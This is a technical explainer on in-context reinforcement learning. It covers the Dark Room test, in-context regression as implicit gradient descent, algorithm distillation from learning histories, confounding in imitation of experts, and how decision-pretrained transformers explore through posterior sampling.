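# In-context reinforcement learning between data fitting and world-directed optimization

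## What is in-context reinforcement learning, and what does it lie between?

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement through trial and error by a neural network whose weights do not change. The network receives a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed, and its actions earn more reward as the record grows. The name comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), but *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to networks with memory that two research groups trained in 2016.

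In-context reinforcement learning looks like data fitting, as when a statistician draws a line through points. It also looks like goal pursuit, since the outputs are actions that change an environment, and the reward goes up.

### The dark room

Laskin and colleagues built a small test called Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid in which one unmarked cell is the goal. In reinforcement learning terms, the room is the *environment*. Its *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent observes only its own coordinates. At each step it takes one of five *actions* (left, right, up, down, stay), and the environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, a number that is 1 on the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. After 20 steps the *episode* ends and the agent returns to the centre, while the goal stays where it was. The *return* is the sum of the rewards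 in an episode. Many definitions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, but this example does not. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has received so far.

Suppose the goal lies three cells to the right of the centre and two cells up. An agent that heads straight there arrives on its fifth move and can stay there, collecting a reward on moves 5 to 20 for a return of 16. An agent that doesn't know where the goal is has to search. It can visit at most 20 of the 80 cells around the centre in one 20-move episode, so a complete search takes at least four episodes. An agent that loses its record at each reset has to start the search again every episode.

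Each goal cell defines a separate task, and experimenters draw tasks from a family called the *task distribution*. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still use the test, in a 10 by 10 version that keeps 20 of the 100 goal cells out of training so that a good score on those 20 cannot come from having seen the same goal in training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning stores experience in the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A forward pass runs the network once from input to output, and a backward pass then computes how to change each weight so that rewarded actions become more likely. In-context reinforcement learning has no backward pass at test time. It instead stores experience in the *context*, the sequence of past observations, actions and rewards that the network receives before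 each new action. The network is usually a *transformer*, which processes sequences by *attention*. At each position, attention compares a query vector with key vectors from other positions and adds up information from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

The policy is π(a | o, C; θ), the probability of action a given the current observation o, the context C and the weights θ. Only o and C change. At the centre of the room with an empty record, a sensible policy might spread its probability over several directions. With the same weights and at the same cell, but with a record that contains a reward three cells to the right and two up, it should favour right and up.

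Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add the condition that the context must carry evidence that can improve later decisions, so responding to a prompt is not enough. They count agents built on language models as in-context reinforcement learning only where context, action and feedback form a loop, which excludes one-shot prompting. Laskin and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning from supplied demonstrations and learning from one's own trial and error.

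### Data fitting inside the network

In-context linear regression is a clear case of learning from supplied examples. The network receives pairs (x, y) generated by an unknown linear function, followed by a new x, and has to output the matching y. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that a trained transformer does this about as well as least squares, the standard method, which picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error. With 20-dimensional inputs, least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer's normalized error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

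One way to get such predictions is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take the one-dimensional model y = wx and the error ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Its slope with respect to w is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at w = 0 equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η against the slope therefore gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the step gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The step gives the correct line, y = 2x, because η happens to equal 1/Σ xᵢ² = 1/5. With η = 0.1, the same step would give w = 1 and a prediction of 3.

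A network can produce this 6 without explicitly computing w. Attention can multiply the new input by each old one (3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6), use the products to weight the old labels (3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30), and scale the sum by 0.2. So it is safer to say that the network behaves *as if* it fitted w to the pairs in its input.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, claimed that small trained transformers really do work this way. They first wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention (attention without its usual softmax normalization) performs exactly one gradient step. Then they trained such a layer from scratch on random regression tasks with ten pairs and ten-dimensional inputs. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-written ones. The layer also went wrong in the same way as gradient descent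 on inputs from outside the training range, which is better evidence than a good score, since many methods score well on familiar data. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant with an extra correction for the curvature of the error. The team itself restricted the finding to small transformers and simple regression problems.

Later results on this claim depend on the network's depth. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved it for a single linear layer. For deeper networks, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found a closer match with iterative Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse that least squares needs. In the two-pair example, that inverse is 1/5. Starting from an estimate of 0.1, Newton's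 method gives w = 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The number of gradient steps needed to match each further Newton step grows quickly, and some single layers in their transformers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. They also note that a later variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method, so whether the transformers are using gradient descent depends partly on how broadly the term is defined.

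Some evidence counts against any single answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that tampered examples that mislead one transformer carry over well between small models but poorly between large ones. This suggests that large models trained from different random starts may arrive at different procedures. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least squares failed when the distribution of prompts shifted, although least squares itself would not.

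*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) calls the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. In its experiments, reordering the examples in prompts changed the outputs of LLaMa-7B, a language model pretrained on natural text. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, because it averages over the examples.

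The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't depend on which exact algorithm a given network runs. In each case, the error on the supplied pairs measures the fit, and the prediction doesn't change those pairs. If the network had output 600 instead of 6, the pairs would still be (1, 2) and (2, 4).

### Choosing by consequences

A planner is at the other end. Give a program a map of the dark room with the goal on it and 20 moves to spend. Before it moves, it works out which cell each action leads to and how much reward it could still collect from there. With k moves left and the goal d cells away, the best remaining return is k − d + 1. From the centre, with the goal five cells away, the ranking is:

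- right or up: 19 moves left, distance 4, return 16
- stay: 19 moves left, distance 5, return 15
- left or down: 19 moves left, distance 6, return 14

The planner moves right or up, finds itself in a new cell, and repeats the calculation. It ranks future states of the room, and its choice brings one of them about. This is world-directed optimization, which means choosing actions by how good the resulting states of an environment are. Reinforcement learning has a matching pair of terms, which Moeini and colleagues define in the usual way. *Policy evaluation* estimates how much reward a policy will collect from each state, and *control* is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

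In-context reinforcement learning shares features with both cases.

| | In-context regression | In-context reinforcement learning | Planner with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is varied | An implicit w, inside the network | Actions, over many steps and episodes | Candidate moves, before making one |
| What scores it | Squared error on the given pairs | Reward from the environment, which enters the context as a number | Predicted return from the resulting state |
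| Do outputs change later inputs? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the clearest difference from regression. A regression network receives its data from somebody else, whereas the agent in the dark room produces its own. If it spends an episode in the left half of the grid, its record contains evidence about only that half, and its next actions have to be based on that record. But a "yes" in that row does not show that an agent is improving. An agent that moved at random would also change its later inputs, though it would raise its return from one episode to the next only by luck.

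The middle entry in the second row is the least certain. The planner is built to use the score in its calculation. An experimenter can see the network's total reward rise, but this does not establish that anything inside the network compares actions by the reward they would bring. A rule that maps certain kinds of record to certain moves could produce the same increase.

### One pass, one action

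Researchers often describe in-context reinforcement learning as a network running a reinforcement learning algorithm "in its forward pass". Moeini and colleagues use the phrase in a hypothesis about why these networks adapt to new tasks. Taken literally, it misplaces the improvement, because one forward pass yields only one action (strictly, a probability for each action, from which the system draws one).

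Suppose a network starts at the centre of the dark room with an empty context. The first pass outputs "right". The room returns the new coordinates and a reward of 0, which are added to the context for the second pass. The first two episodes take 40 passes, and each has a return of 0. On pass 53, the thirteenth move of the third episode, the agent reaches the goal and a reward of 1 enters the context for the first time. The agent stays at the goal, and the episode ends with a return of 8. The fourth episode begins on pass 61 with the agent back at the centre, but the context now contains the rewarded coordinates. The agent reaches the goal in five moves, and the return is 16.

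The returns of 0, 0, 8 and 16 show improvement across many passes. Repeating a single pass, such as pass 61, on the same context always gives the same probabilities. To improve, the agent needs a loop in which the network's output affects the room, the result is added to the context, and the updated context becomes the input to the next pass. In the evaluation by Laskin and colleagues, this loop ran for 1,000 episodes, or 20,000 passes in Dark Room. Their context was a queue of only the most recent steps, so old evidence eventually dropped out, and the agent replaced it by continuing to visit the goal.

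The phrase is partly accurate, because a forward pass can carry out one step of a learning algorithm by turning a record of poor play into probabilities for better play. Laskin and colleagues use "algorithm" in this sense, for a policy that depends on a history long enough to span several episodes. The phrase can also be literally true of policy evaluation. Moeini and colleagues report a proof that a transformer can run temporal difference learning within a forward pass. That method corrects the estimated value of a state using the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. But policy evaluation of this kind belongs in the regression column of the table, despite the name, because the record is given and the output is an estimate that changes nothing in the environment.

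### Training and deployment

People can place these networks in the middle for two different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart. One concerns how the network came about. In algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, the training loss is

−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where aₜ is the action that some other learner took at step t, hₜ₋₁ the record up to that point and oₜ the current observation. The loss falls when the network gives the recorded action a higher probability. It contains no term that asks for more reward, although past rewards are part of the record. A wrong prediction during training costs some loss and moves nobody anywhere, since the episode is already over. This is data fitting in the plainest sense. Put the same network in the room and its output becomes a move, with a reward to follow.

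The other reason is that the loss is a poor guide to what the network does after training, which is the subject of the table. Some researchers train on reward, by letting the network act during training and adjusting its weights towards higher returns. Once the weights are frozen, such a network can belong in the same column as one whose loss never included reward. Conversely, networks trained with similar losses can behave differently in use. The regression transformer also learned from a penalty on wrong predictions, but in use its outputs never come back to it as data.

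## How can a network trained only to predict actions come to earn more reward?

The loss in algorithm distillation contains no term for increasing reward, so the recorded actions must explain any rise in reward after training. Laskin and colleagues recorded their learners as the learners improved. Later actions in each record tend to earn more than earlier ones, so a network that correctly continues such a record also continues the improvement.

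### Recording the learners

The experimenters first draw a task, such as reaching one goal cell in the dark room, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it from scratch. This *source algorithm* updates the weights of its own network until it solves the task. They save every observation, action and reward in order, from the first aimless steps to the finished policy, as a *learning history*. They repeat this with fresh weights for many other tasks.

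They then train one transformer on the whole collection. Each training example is a stretch of several episodes from a random point in a random history, and the transformer predicts each action from the earlier part of the stretch. The loss for each action is the negative natural log of the probability the transformer gave to the recorded action, so a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. To limit overfitting, Laskin and colleagues hid a random 30 to 50 percent of the input during training.

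Finally they freeze the weights and let the transformer act in a new task, with an empty context and no demonstration.

### Why predicting a learner means improving on it

Suppose a stretch covers episodes 400 to 403 of a history, and the next action comes from episode 404. The source algorithm kept updating its weights, so the policy behind that action is usually a little better than the policies behind the earlier episodes. A transformer that reproduced the average behaviour in its context would be slightly out of date. To predict more accurately, it has to infer both the current policy and how that policy is changing. Laskin and colleagues call this mapping, from a record of play to somewhat better play, a policy improvement operator.

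Learning this can reduce the loss only slightly. Suppose that going right at a fork leads to the goal, and that the source algorithm goes right with probability 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 in four successive episodes (the numbers are invented). In the fourth episode, predicting the average of the first three, 0.52, instead of 0.56 adds only 0.003 to a loss of about 0.69 per action. If the record held only every tenth episode, the same rate of progress could give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Predicting the average of the first three, 0.5, instead of 0.9 would then more than double the loss, from 0.33 to 0.69.

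The context also has to be long enough to contain some improvement. When Laskin and colleagues varied its length, the first signs of learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, probably because it then still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins. Near-optimal learning required contexts of two to four episodes.

Here is how a run might go in a dark room whose goal is three cells left of the centre and one down. This goal was not among the training tasks. The best possible return is 17. The returns are again invented.

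- Episode 1: The learners in the training data left the centre in every direction, depending on their goals, so the first probabilities are close to even. The agent wanders and earns 0.
- Episode 2: The agent crosses the goal cell on move 11, receives a reward and walks on, as beginners in the data often did. The return is 1.
- Episode 3: In the histories, a reward at some cell led to a weight update that made the moves towards it more likely. Stretches with one such reward therefore tend to continue with play that leans towards the rewarded cell. The transformer's probabilities shift left and down, and the return is 5.
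- Episodes 4 and 5: The record now looks like that of a half-trained learner, and half-trained learners went on to play better. The returns are 12 and 17.

If the transformer had only reproduced the policy in its context, it would have stayed near a return of 1. To test whether it did more than this, Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance with play that ranged from nearly random to nearly expert, generated by the source algorithm on held-out tasks. Algorithm distillation improved every one of these policies to near-optimal, and reached that level sooner when the starting policy was better. A transformer trained only on expert play improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the policy in its context.

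### The experiments

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot identify by looking, so it has to learn them by trial and error. They compared algorithm distillation with the expert-only transformer and with RL², a network with memory, trained directly on reward for a billion steps. They treated RL²'s final performance as an approximate upper bound.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Source algorithm | Algorithm distillation | Trained on experts only |
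|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The rewarding arms among 10, in 100 pulls | UCB | Learns, even when the rewarded arms change | Better than chance on familiar tasks only |
| Dark Room | One cell of 81 | A3C | Level with RL² | Flat or falling |
| Dark Room (Hard) | One cell of 289, which pays only once | A3C | Level with RL² | Flat or falling |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | A3C | Level with RL² | Slight improvement |
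| Watermaze | A hidden platform, from camera images | DQN | Within 13% of RL² | Flat or falling |

A bandit is a row of slot machine arms with unknown payouts. UCB, the source algorithm for the bandit, scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, then pulls the arm with the highest score. A3C and DQN are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the Dark environments and 4,000 for Watermaze.

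In the bandit's training tasks, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time, and at test they were mostly on even-numbered arms just as often. RL² learned tasks like those in training but not the switched ones. Algorithm distillation learned both, and after the switch it did nearly as well as UCB itself.

Key-to-Door is the better test of whether the network has just memorized tasks. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. The transformer still came close to the best possible return on mostly new test tasks. In a separate experiment, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no learning on new ones. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little within 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best.

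Sam Marks has proposed a simpler explanation of these results than a distilled reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Learning faster than the source

The transformer also needed fewer steps in a new task than its source algorithm did. In the Dark environments, the source algorithm was A3C, which ran 100 *actors*, copies of the agent that act in parallel and share one set of weights. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately. By the time one actor has finished five episodes, the shared weights can reflect about 500. Each history therefore shows more improvement per episode than A3C actually achieved, and the transformer learns to improve at that faster pace.

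Keeping only every tenth episode from A3C with a single actor had a similar effect. This cut each history from 2,000 episodes to 200, and the transformer trained on the shortened histories learned much faster than the source algorithm.

The saving includes only steps in the new task. Before the transformer could learn quickly, the source algorithm had to run to completion on thousands of other tasks. The source algorithm also ended with slightly higher returns than the transformer, although it needed separate weights for each task.

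### Why copying experts fails

The simpler method of recording only experts, without the learning, failed. The expert-only transformer had the same architecture as the one in algorithm distillation, and its contexts also spanned several episodes, so the failure must come from the data. Laskin and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar situations, since an agent in a new task first has to search and the training data contain no searching. They think the transformer improved slightly in Key-to-Door because the agent starts each episode there in a random place, sometimes right by the key.

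*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already described a different problem that more data would not solve. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of this expert, without access to what the expert knew, correctly gives each box a probability of ½. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

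Suppose the model now chooses box 1, in effect by tossing a coin. The choice enters its record, where it looks the same as an expert's choice. The model again predicts the prize with certainty, but the true probability is ½. The location of the prize is a *confounder*. It influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, but not the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means using the action to predict consequences but not as evidence about anything that came before.

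Their bandit example shows how the error persists even when feedback arrives. One of five arms gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, the failure multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, rather than any given other arm, by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the same odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The net factor is 2, so the model's probability that arm 3 is the best one rises from 20 to 33 percent after a failure. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 8 percent.

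The simulated runs in Ortega and colleagues fit this arithmetic. The model that read its own actions as evidence found the best arm, arm 1, in only one of three runs. In another it settled on arm 2, and in the third it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received five rewards. The model that treated its actions as interventions found arm 1 in all three runs, and 14 of the last 15 pulls in those runs were of arm 1.

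This example also shows that confounding can cause errors even without unfamiliar situations. Because the expert is noisy, every sequence of pulls and rewards can occur in the training data, yet the model still goes wrong. In the dark room, both problems probably contribute, though this is an inference because the published returns cannot separate them. An agent trained only on expert data might take its first step to the right by chance. In the training data, experts stepped right because the goal was on that side, so the agent keeps going right and stops at some plausible cell. There it receives a reward of 0, which no expert standing still had ever received, so the training data do not show what to do next.

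Asking the model for successful play doesn't solve the problem. In the box game, the experts always won, so restricting the records to winners still leaves each box at ½. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in which the hidden factor is the player's skill. In its card game, three diamonds in a row always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time. Two thirds of the winning random players therefore started with a heart, so a model trained on random play and asked for a winner's first card will usually play a heart, even though it would go on to complete the three diamonds if it started with one.

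All the known remedies need more than a fixed set of expert records. Ortega and colleagues have the model act during training while an expert states what the expert would have done at each point. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes training a separate model to infer the hidden factor, using data from the imitator's own exploration. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for finite tasks with a single reward at the end, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusions and leads to optimal play in the limit.

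### A record with nothing missing

Algorithm distillation trains on a fixed set of records, and when the network runs, its own actions enter the context as in the expert-only case. Ortega and colleagues remark that reading one's own actions as evidence is harmless if there is no hidden confounder. Applied to learning histories, this remark explains why they can work where expert records fail. The derivation below is an inference from the two papers, and neither reports it.

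Write hᵢ for everything in the record before action aᵢ. By Bayes' rule,

P(task | record) ∝ P(task) × ∏ P(aᵢ | hᵢ, task) × ∏ P(outcomeᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ, task).

The first product is the probability of the recorded actions, and the second is the probability of what followed them. An expert knows the task, so the first product differs from task to task, and the actions are evidence about the task. A learner that starts with no knowledge of the task can respond only to what is already in hᵢ, so P(aᵢ | hᵢ, task) equals P(aᵢ | hᵢ). This is the same for every task, so the first product cancels. That leaves P(task) times the probability of the outcomes, which is the formula that Ortega and colleagues give for actions treated as interventions.

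With a complete learning history, it doesn't matter whether the source algorithm or the network chose the actions. If UCB chooses arm 3, that choice follows from earlier pulls and payouts that are all in the record, so it adds no information about the arms. The same is true when the network chooses. The record also omits the source algorithm's initial weights, but this doesn't matter here because the experimenters draw them independently of the task.

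It follows that a perfect predictor of complete histories would reproduce the source algorithm's own learning curve, at least on tasks whose records resemble those in training. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, describe the ideal network differently. They derive its action probabilities as

∑ P(task | record) × P(action | record, task),

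summed over tasks, and interpret this as posterior sampling, which means drawing a task from one's current beliefs and acting as if it were the true one. With a complete record, the second term is the same for every task, so the sum reduces to the source algorithm's ordinary rule, and the beliefs about tasks drop out.

This would also explain the bandit result. Moving the rewards from odd to even arms changes how often each record occurs, but not what UCB does after a given record. A network trained on reward, however, gains from favouring the odd arms before it has any evidence.

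### What the records leave out

Real training data do not fully meet this condition, partly because of the tricks that make the transformer faster than its source. One of 100 actors may start heading for the upper right because the other 99 have been finding rewards there, but its own history doesn't include those rewards. The move itself is then evidence that the goal is in the upper right, as it would be with an expert. A network trained on such data could drift to the upper right by chance and then keep going because it had started. Keeping only every tenth episode has a similar effect, since the learner had seen the nine episodes in between that the record omits.

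Cut-off contexts also leave out information. Suppose a learner has searched the left half of the room and now avoids it, but the episodes in which it searched there have dropped out of the context. Nothing in the remaining context shows why it avoids the left half. A network that happened to avoid the left half for a while might continue to do so, as if it had searched there.

Training stretches start at random points in a history, so even an empty context can leave out earlier plays. In the box example, suppose a learner plays twice without the prize moving. It opens a random box on day one and, having seen the contents, the right box on day two. If training stretches start on either day equally often, an empty context doesn't show which day it is. After the network's first choice, the prediction that fits the data is therefore a ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ chance of a prize. The true chance is ½,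 which a network trained only on complete records would predict correctly.

The mistake is harmless in this game because opening the box reveals the answer. It is also harmless in the dark room, where a reward of 1 reveals the goal. Ortega and colleagues expect little damage wherever observations are informative, and the good results of algorithm distillation are consistent with that. The damage should be greatest where rewards are rare, noisy or late. One could measure it by replacing some of the network's earlier actions with random ones, running those in the environment, and checking whether the network's later choices follow the random actions more closely than the source algorithm's choices would given the same history.

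Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) describe an apparent counterexample in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*. For their image-based tasks, they had no real learners, so they used an oracle that knew the goal throughout. They made its actions noisy at first and steadily less so, which produced records that look like learning. Their best network still came close to optimal returns in a 3D version of the dark room.

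The bandit arithmetic suggests an explanation. The noisy expert there is in effect an oracle that picks at random half the time. If it picked at random 90 percent of the time, it would pull the best arm with probability 0.28 and each other arm with probability 0.18, so a pull would multiply the odds that the arm is best by only about 1.6. A failed pull would then count against the arm, as it should. Early in these histories the oracle's actions reveal very little, and by the time they reveal more, the record usually contains rewards that show where the goal is. How much an action reveals beyond what the record already shows therefore seems to matter more than whether the actor knew the answer.

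A short context also causes forgetting. Ma and colleagues built a bandit task in which 50 pulls are followed by 50 meaningless steps without reward and then 50 more pulls of the same arms. A transformer with a short context lost its earlier experience during the interruption and had to explore again. A transformer whose context covered the entire history handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length it was trained on, but did much worse when they lasted 100 or 200 steps.

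Their own method, recurrent algorithm distillation, uses two transformers. When the record of recent steps is full, one transformer compresses it and the previous summary into a fixed number of vectors. The other predicts the source algorithm's actions from that summary and the latest steps. The method performed about as well as UCB at all the interruption lengths. It also beat ordinary algorithm distillation in the dark room and in Key-to-Door, and could use a shorter context. In Key-to-Door, it did worse than two methods that need extra information, either the optimal actions or a desired return. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their source algorithm, which had learned the task poorly.

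### Choosing the histories

A network that imitates a learner also imitates the learner's faults. Run and Ding regard the distribution of histories as the critical design choice in these methods. They note that noisy histories may be closer to real use but can make it unclear what the network should learn.

*Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data but not the training method. It scores each learning history on two properties. *Improvement* is the sum of the average return and the gap between the best and worst returns, divided by twice the best return available in the task. To calculate *stability*, the average size of the drops from one episode to the next is divided by the best available return, and the result is subtracted from 1. If the best available return is 16, a learner with returns of 0,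 4, 8 and 16 scores 0.72 for improvement and 1 for stability. A learner with returns of 0, 16, 0 and 16 earns more in total, but scores 0.75 for improvement and 0 for stability. The filter adds the two scores and keeps each history with a probability that rises from 0 for the lowest sum in a task to 1 for the highest. It goes through the histories repeatedly until the data set is back to its original size, so high-scoring histories can appear several times.

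Filtering raised algorithm distillation's average test return by 25.1 percent in the dark room and by an average of 8.8 percent across four such grid tasks. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the learners with agents that moved at random, the average gain was 27.8 percent. Most of this gain came from the dark room, where return rose by 90.7 percent, compared with only 1.2 percent in Key-to-Door.

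By the argument above, filtering should also bring back a little confounding. A beginner who happens to step towards the goal finds it sooner and gets a better score, so the filter keeps that history more often. Even a beginner's random first step is therefore weak evidence of where the goal is in the filtered data. The gains suggest that this does less harm than the bad histories did.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the source algorithm altogether. Its tasks add costs, such as a cost for hitting an obstacle, and give the agent a budget for them. In earlier evaluations, networks trained on the histories of a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm had adapted badly. Their returns stayed below zero in every episode of two simulated running tasks, and in a task where a car has to find a hidden goal, the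 car rarely reached it.

The new teacher is a hand-designed program. In tasks with a hidden goal, it searches until it receives its first reward, then heads for the goal as well as the remaining budget allows. It isn't given the goal or the hazards, and it bases its actions only on inputs that the student will also have. This is close to the condition in the derivation above, but Kwon and colleagues give a different reason for the redesign. They say a student can learn only behaviour that appears in its histories, and the old histories contained no examples of efficient search.

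Networks trained on the new histories, with no other change to the method, reached the car's goal in 49 percent of their final episodes. The goals in this task were near the centre during training and near the edges at test. In a similar task with a simpler robot, the success rate was only 17 percent. Returns in the running tasks were well above zero, but in one of them the return fell after the first episode as the agent cut its costs, so a positive return there does not mean that reward kept rising. The teacher also needs separate search rules for each environment, which a general learning algorithm would not.

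### An unstable ability

Even with good histories, training doesn't reliably produce a network that learns in context. Zisman and colleagues cite earlier findings that this ability is hard to predict from the loss and can disappear as training continues, when the network switches from using its context to relying on what it has stored in its weights. The invented fork in the dark room suggests one reason the loss is a poor predictor. Predicting the improvement there lowered the loss by only 0.003, so two networks with nearly the same loss could differ in whether they improve at all.

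Zisman and colleagues tried to make the ability easier to learn by building part of it into the network. They added attention heads that follow a fixed rule, finding earlier places in the record where the same last few entries occurred and passing on what came next. They trained this version and ordinary algorithm distillation on 1,000 histories from 60 dark-room tasks, trying many randomly chosen training settings, such as learning rates. The modified version needed just over 20 attempts to produce a near-optimal network, and the ordinary version needed more than 400. In Key-to-Door, the modified version needed up to 27 times less data than Laskin and colleagues had used. When the training data covered only 10 goals, neither version learned to find new ones.

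## How does predicting the best action produce exploration?

Algorithm distillation learns to explore by imitating a learner that explored. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) did without such a learner. They trained a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a record of play in that task, which could be entirely random. The resulting *decision-pretrained transformer* still tries different actions when it starts a new task with an empty record.

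### Training on the answer

To build one training example, the experimenters draw a task, collect a set of interactions with it, and pick a *query state*, the situation for which the network has to predict an action. The label is the optimal action in that state. In the dark room, the interactions might be 100 random steps, the query state a cell three rows below the goal, and the label "up". The loss is

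−log M(a* | s, D),

where M is the network's probability, a* the optimal action, s the query state and D the interactions. Lee and colleagues add up this loss over every initial part of D, so the network also practises on records with only a few interactions.

The labels come from an expert who knows the task, as did the records that failed in algorithm distillation. But here the expert's knowledge enters only through the labels, and the actions in the context can be chosen without any knowledge of the task.

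The trained network can be used offline or online with the same weights. Offline, the agent receives a fixed record and takes the action with the highest probability. Online, the record starts empty, and the agent samples each action from the network's probabilities and adds each finished episode to the record.

### Why the answer is a probability

Many different tasks can produce the same record, so training examples with the same D and s can have different labels. Let P(a | s, D) be the share of these examples whose label is a. Their average loss is

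−Σ P(a | s, D) log M(a | s, D),

and this is smallest when M equals P. Suppose the shares of two actions are 0.2 and 0.8. A network that outputs these shares has an average loss of 0.50. An even split costs 0.69, and near-certainty, 0.01 and 0.99, costs 0.93. The loss therefore penalizes a network for being more certain than the record justifies.

Sorting the examples by task gives

P(a* = a | s, D) = ∫ π*_τ(a | s) P(τ | D) dτ,

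where τ is a task, π*_τ its optimal policy, and P(τ | D) the *posterior*, the probability of each task after seeing the record. The query state doesn't affect the posterior because the experimenters pick it without regard to the task. The sum that Ma, Zheng and Xiao derived for algorithm distillation has the same form, but here the task doesn't drop out, because the label depends on it.

Posterior sampling, usually called Thompson sampling for bandits, draws one task from the posterior P(τ | D) and acts optimally for it. Its probability of taking action a is the same integral. Actions sampled from a perfectly trained network therefore have the same distribution as actions chosen by posterior sampling. This is useful because computing the posterior is usually intractable, while the network needs only one forward pass to choose an action.

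*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the network as implicitly constructing a posterior, sampling a task and following that task's optimal policy, and calls this account rigorously proved. The proof concerns only the probabilities of the resulting actions, so it does not show that the network carries out these steps. It would hold equally for a lookup table with the same probabilities.

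### Exploration as leftover uncertainty

Suppose one of two arms pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and both orders are equally likely. With an empty record, each arm is the correct label half the time, so the network should give each a probability of ½. Say the agent pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. That happens with probability 0.2 if arm 1 is the good arm and 0.8 if it is the bad one, so

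P(arm 1 is best) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The network should now pick arm 1 with probability 0.2. Say the agent pulls arm 2 next and is paid. Then

P(arm 1 is best) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 1/17,

or about 6 percent. The agent still tries arm 1 occasionally, and does so less often as the evidence builds up.

The loss does not reward gathering information. In this example exploration is wasteful, because one arm is good exactly when the other is bad, so pulling either arm is equally informative. After the first failure, always choosing arm 2 would earn 0.68 on average on the next pull, while the network's mixture earns 0.61 and provides no extra information.

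The same behaviour helps when the arms are independent. Suppose arm A is known to succeed half the time, while arm B succeeds with probability 0.9 in 40 percent of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. An agent that always takes the more probable label pulls A forever and learns nothing about B. An agent that samples its label instead pulls B with probability 0.4 at first. One success raises that probability to 0.86, and one failure lowers it to 0.07. Always pulling A gives an average of 50 successes per hundred pulls. An agent that knew which kind of arm B was would average 66, and the sampling agent gets closer to that as it learns.

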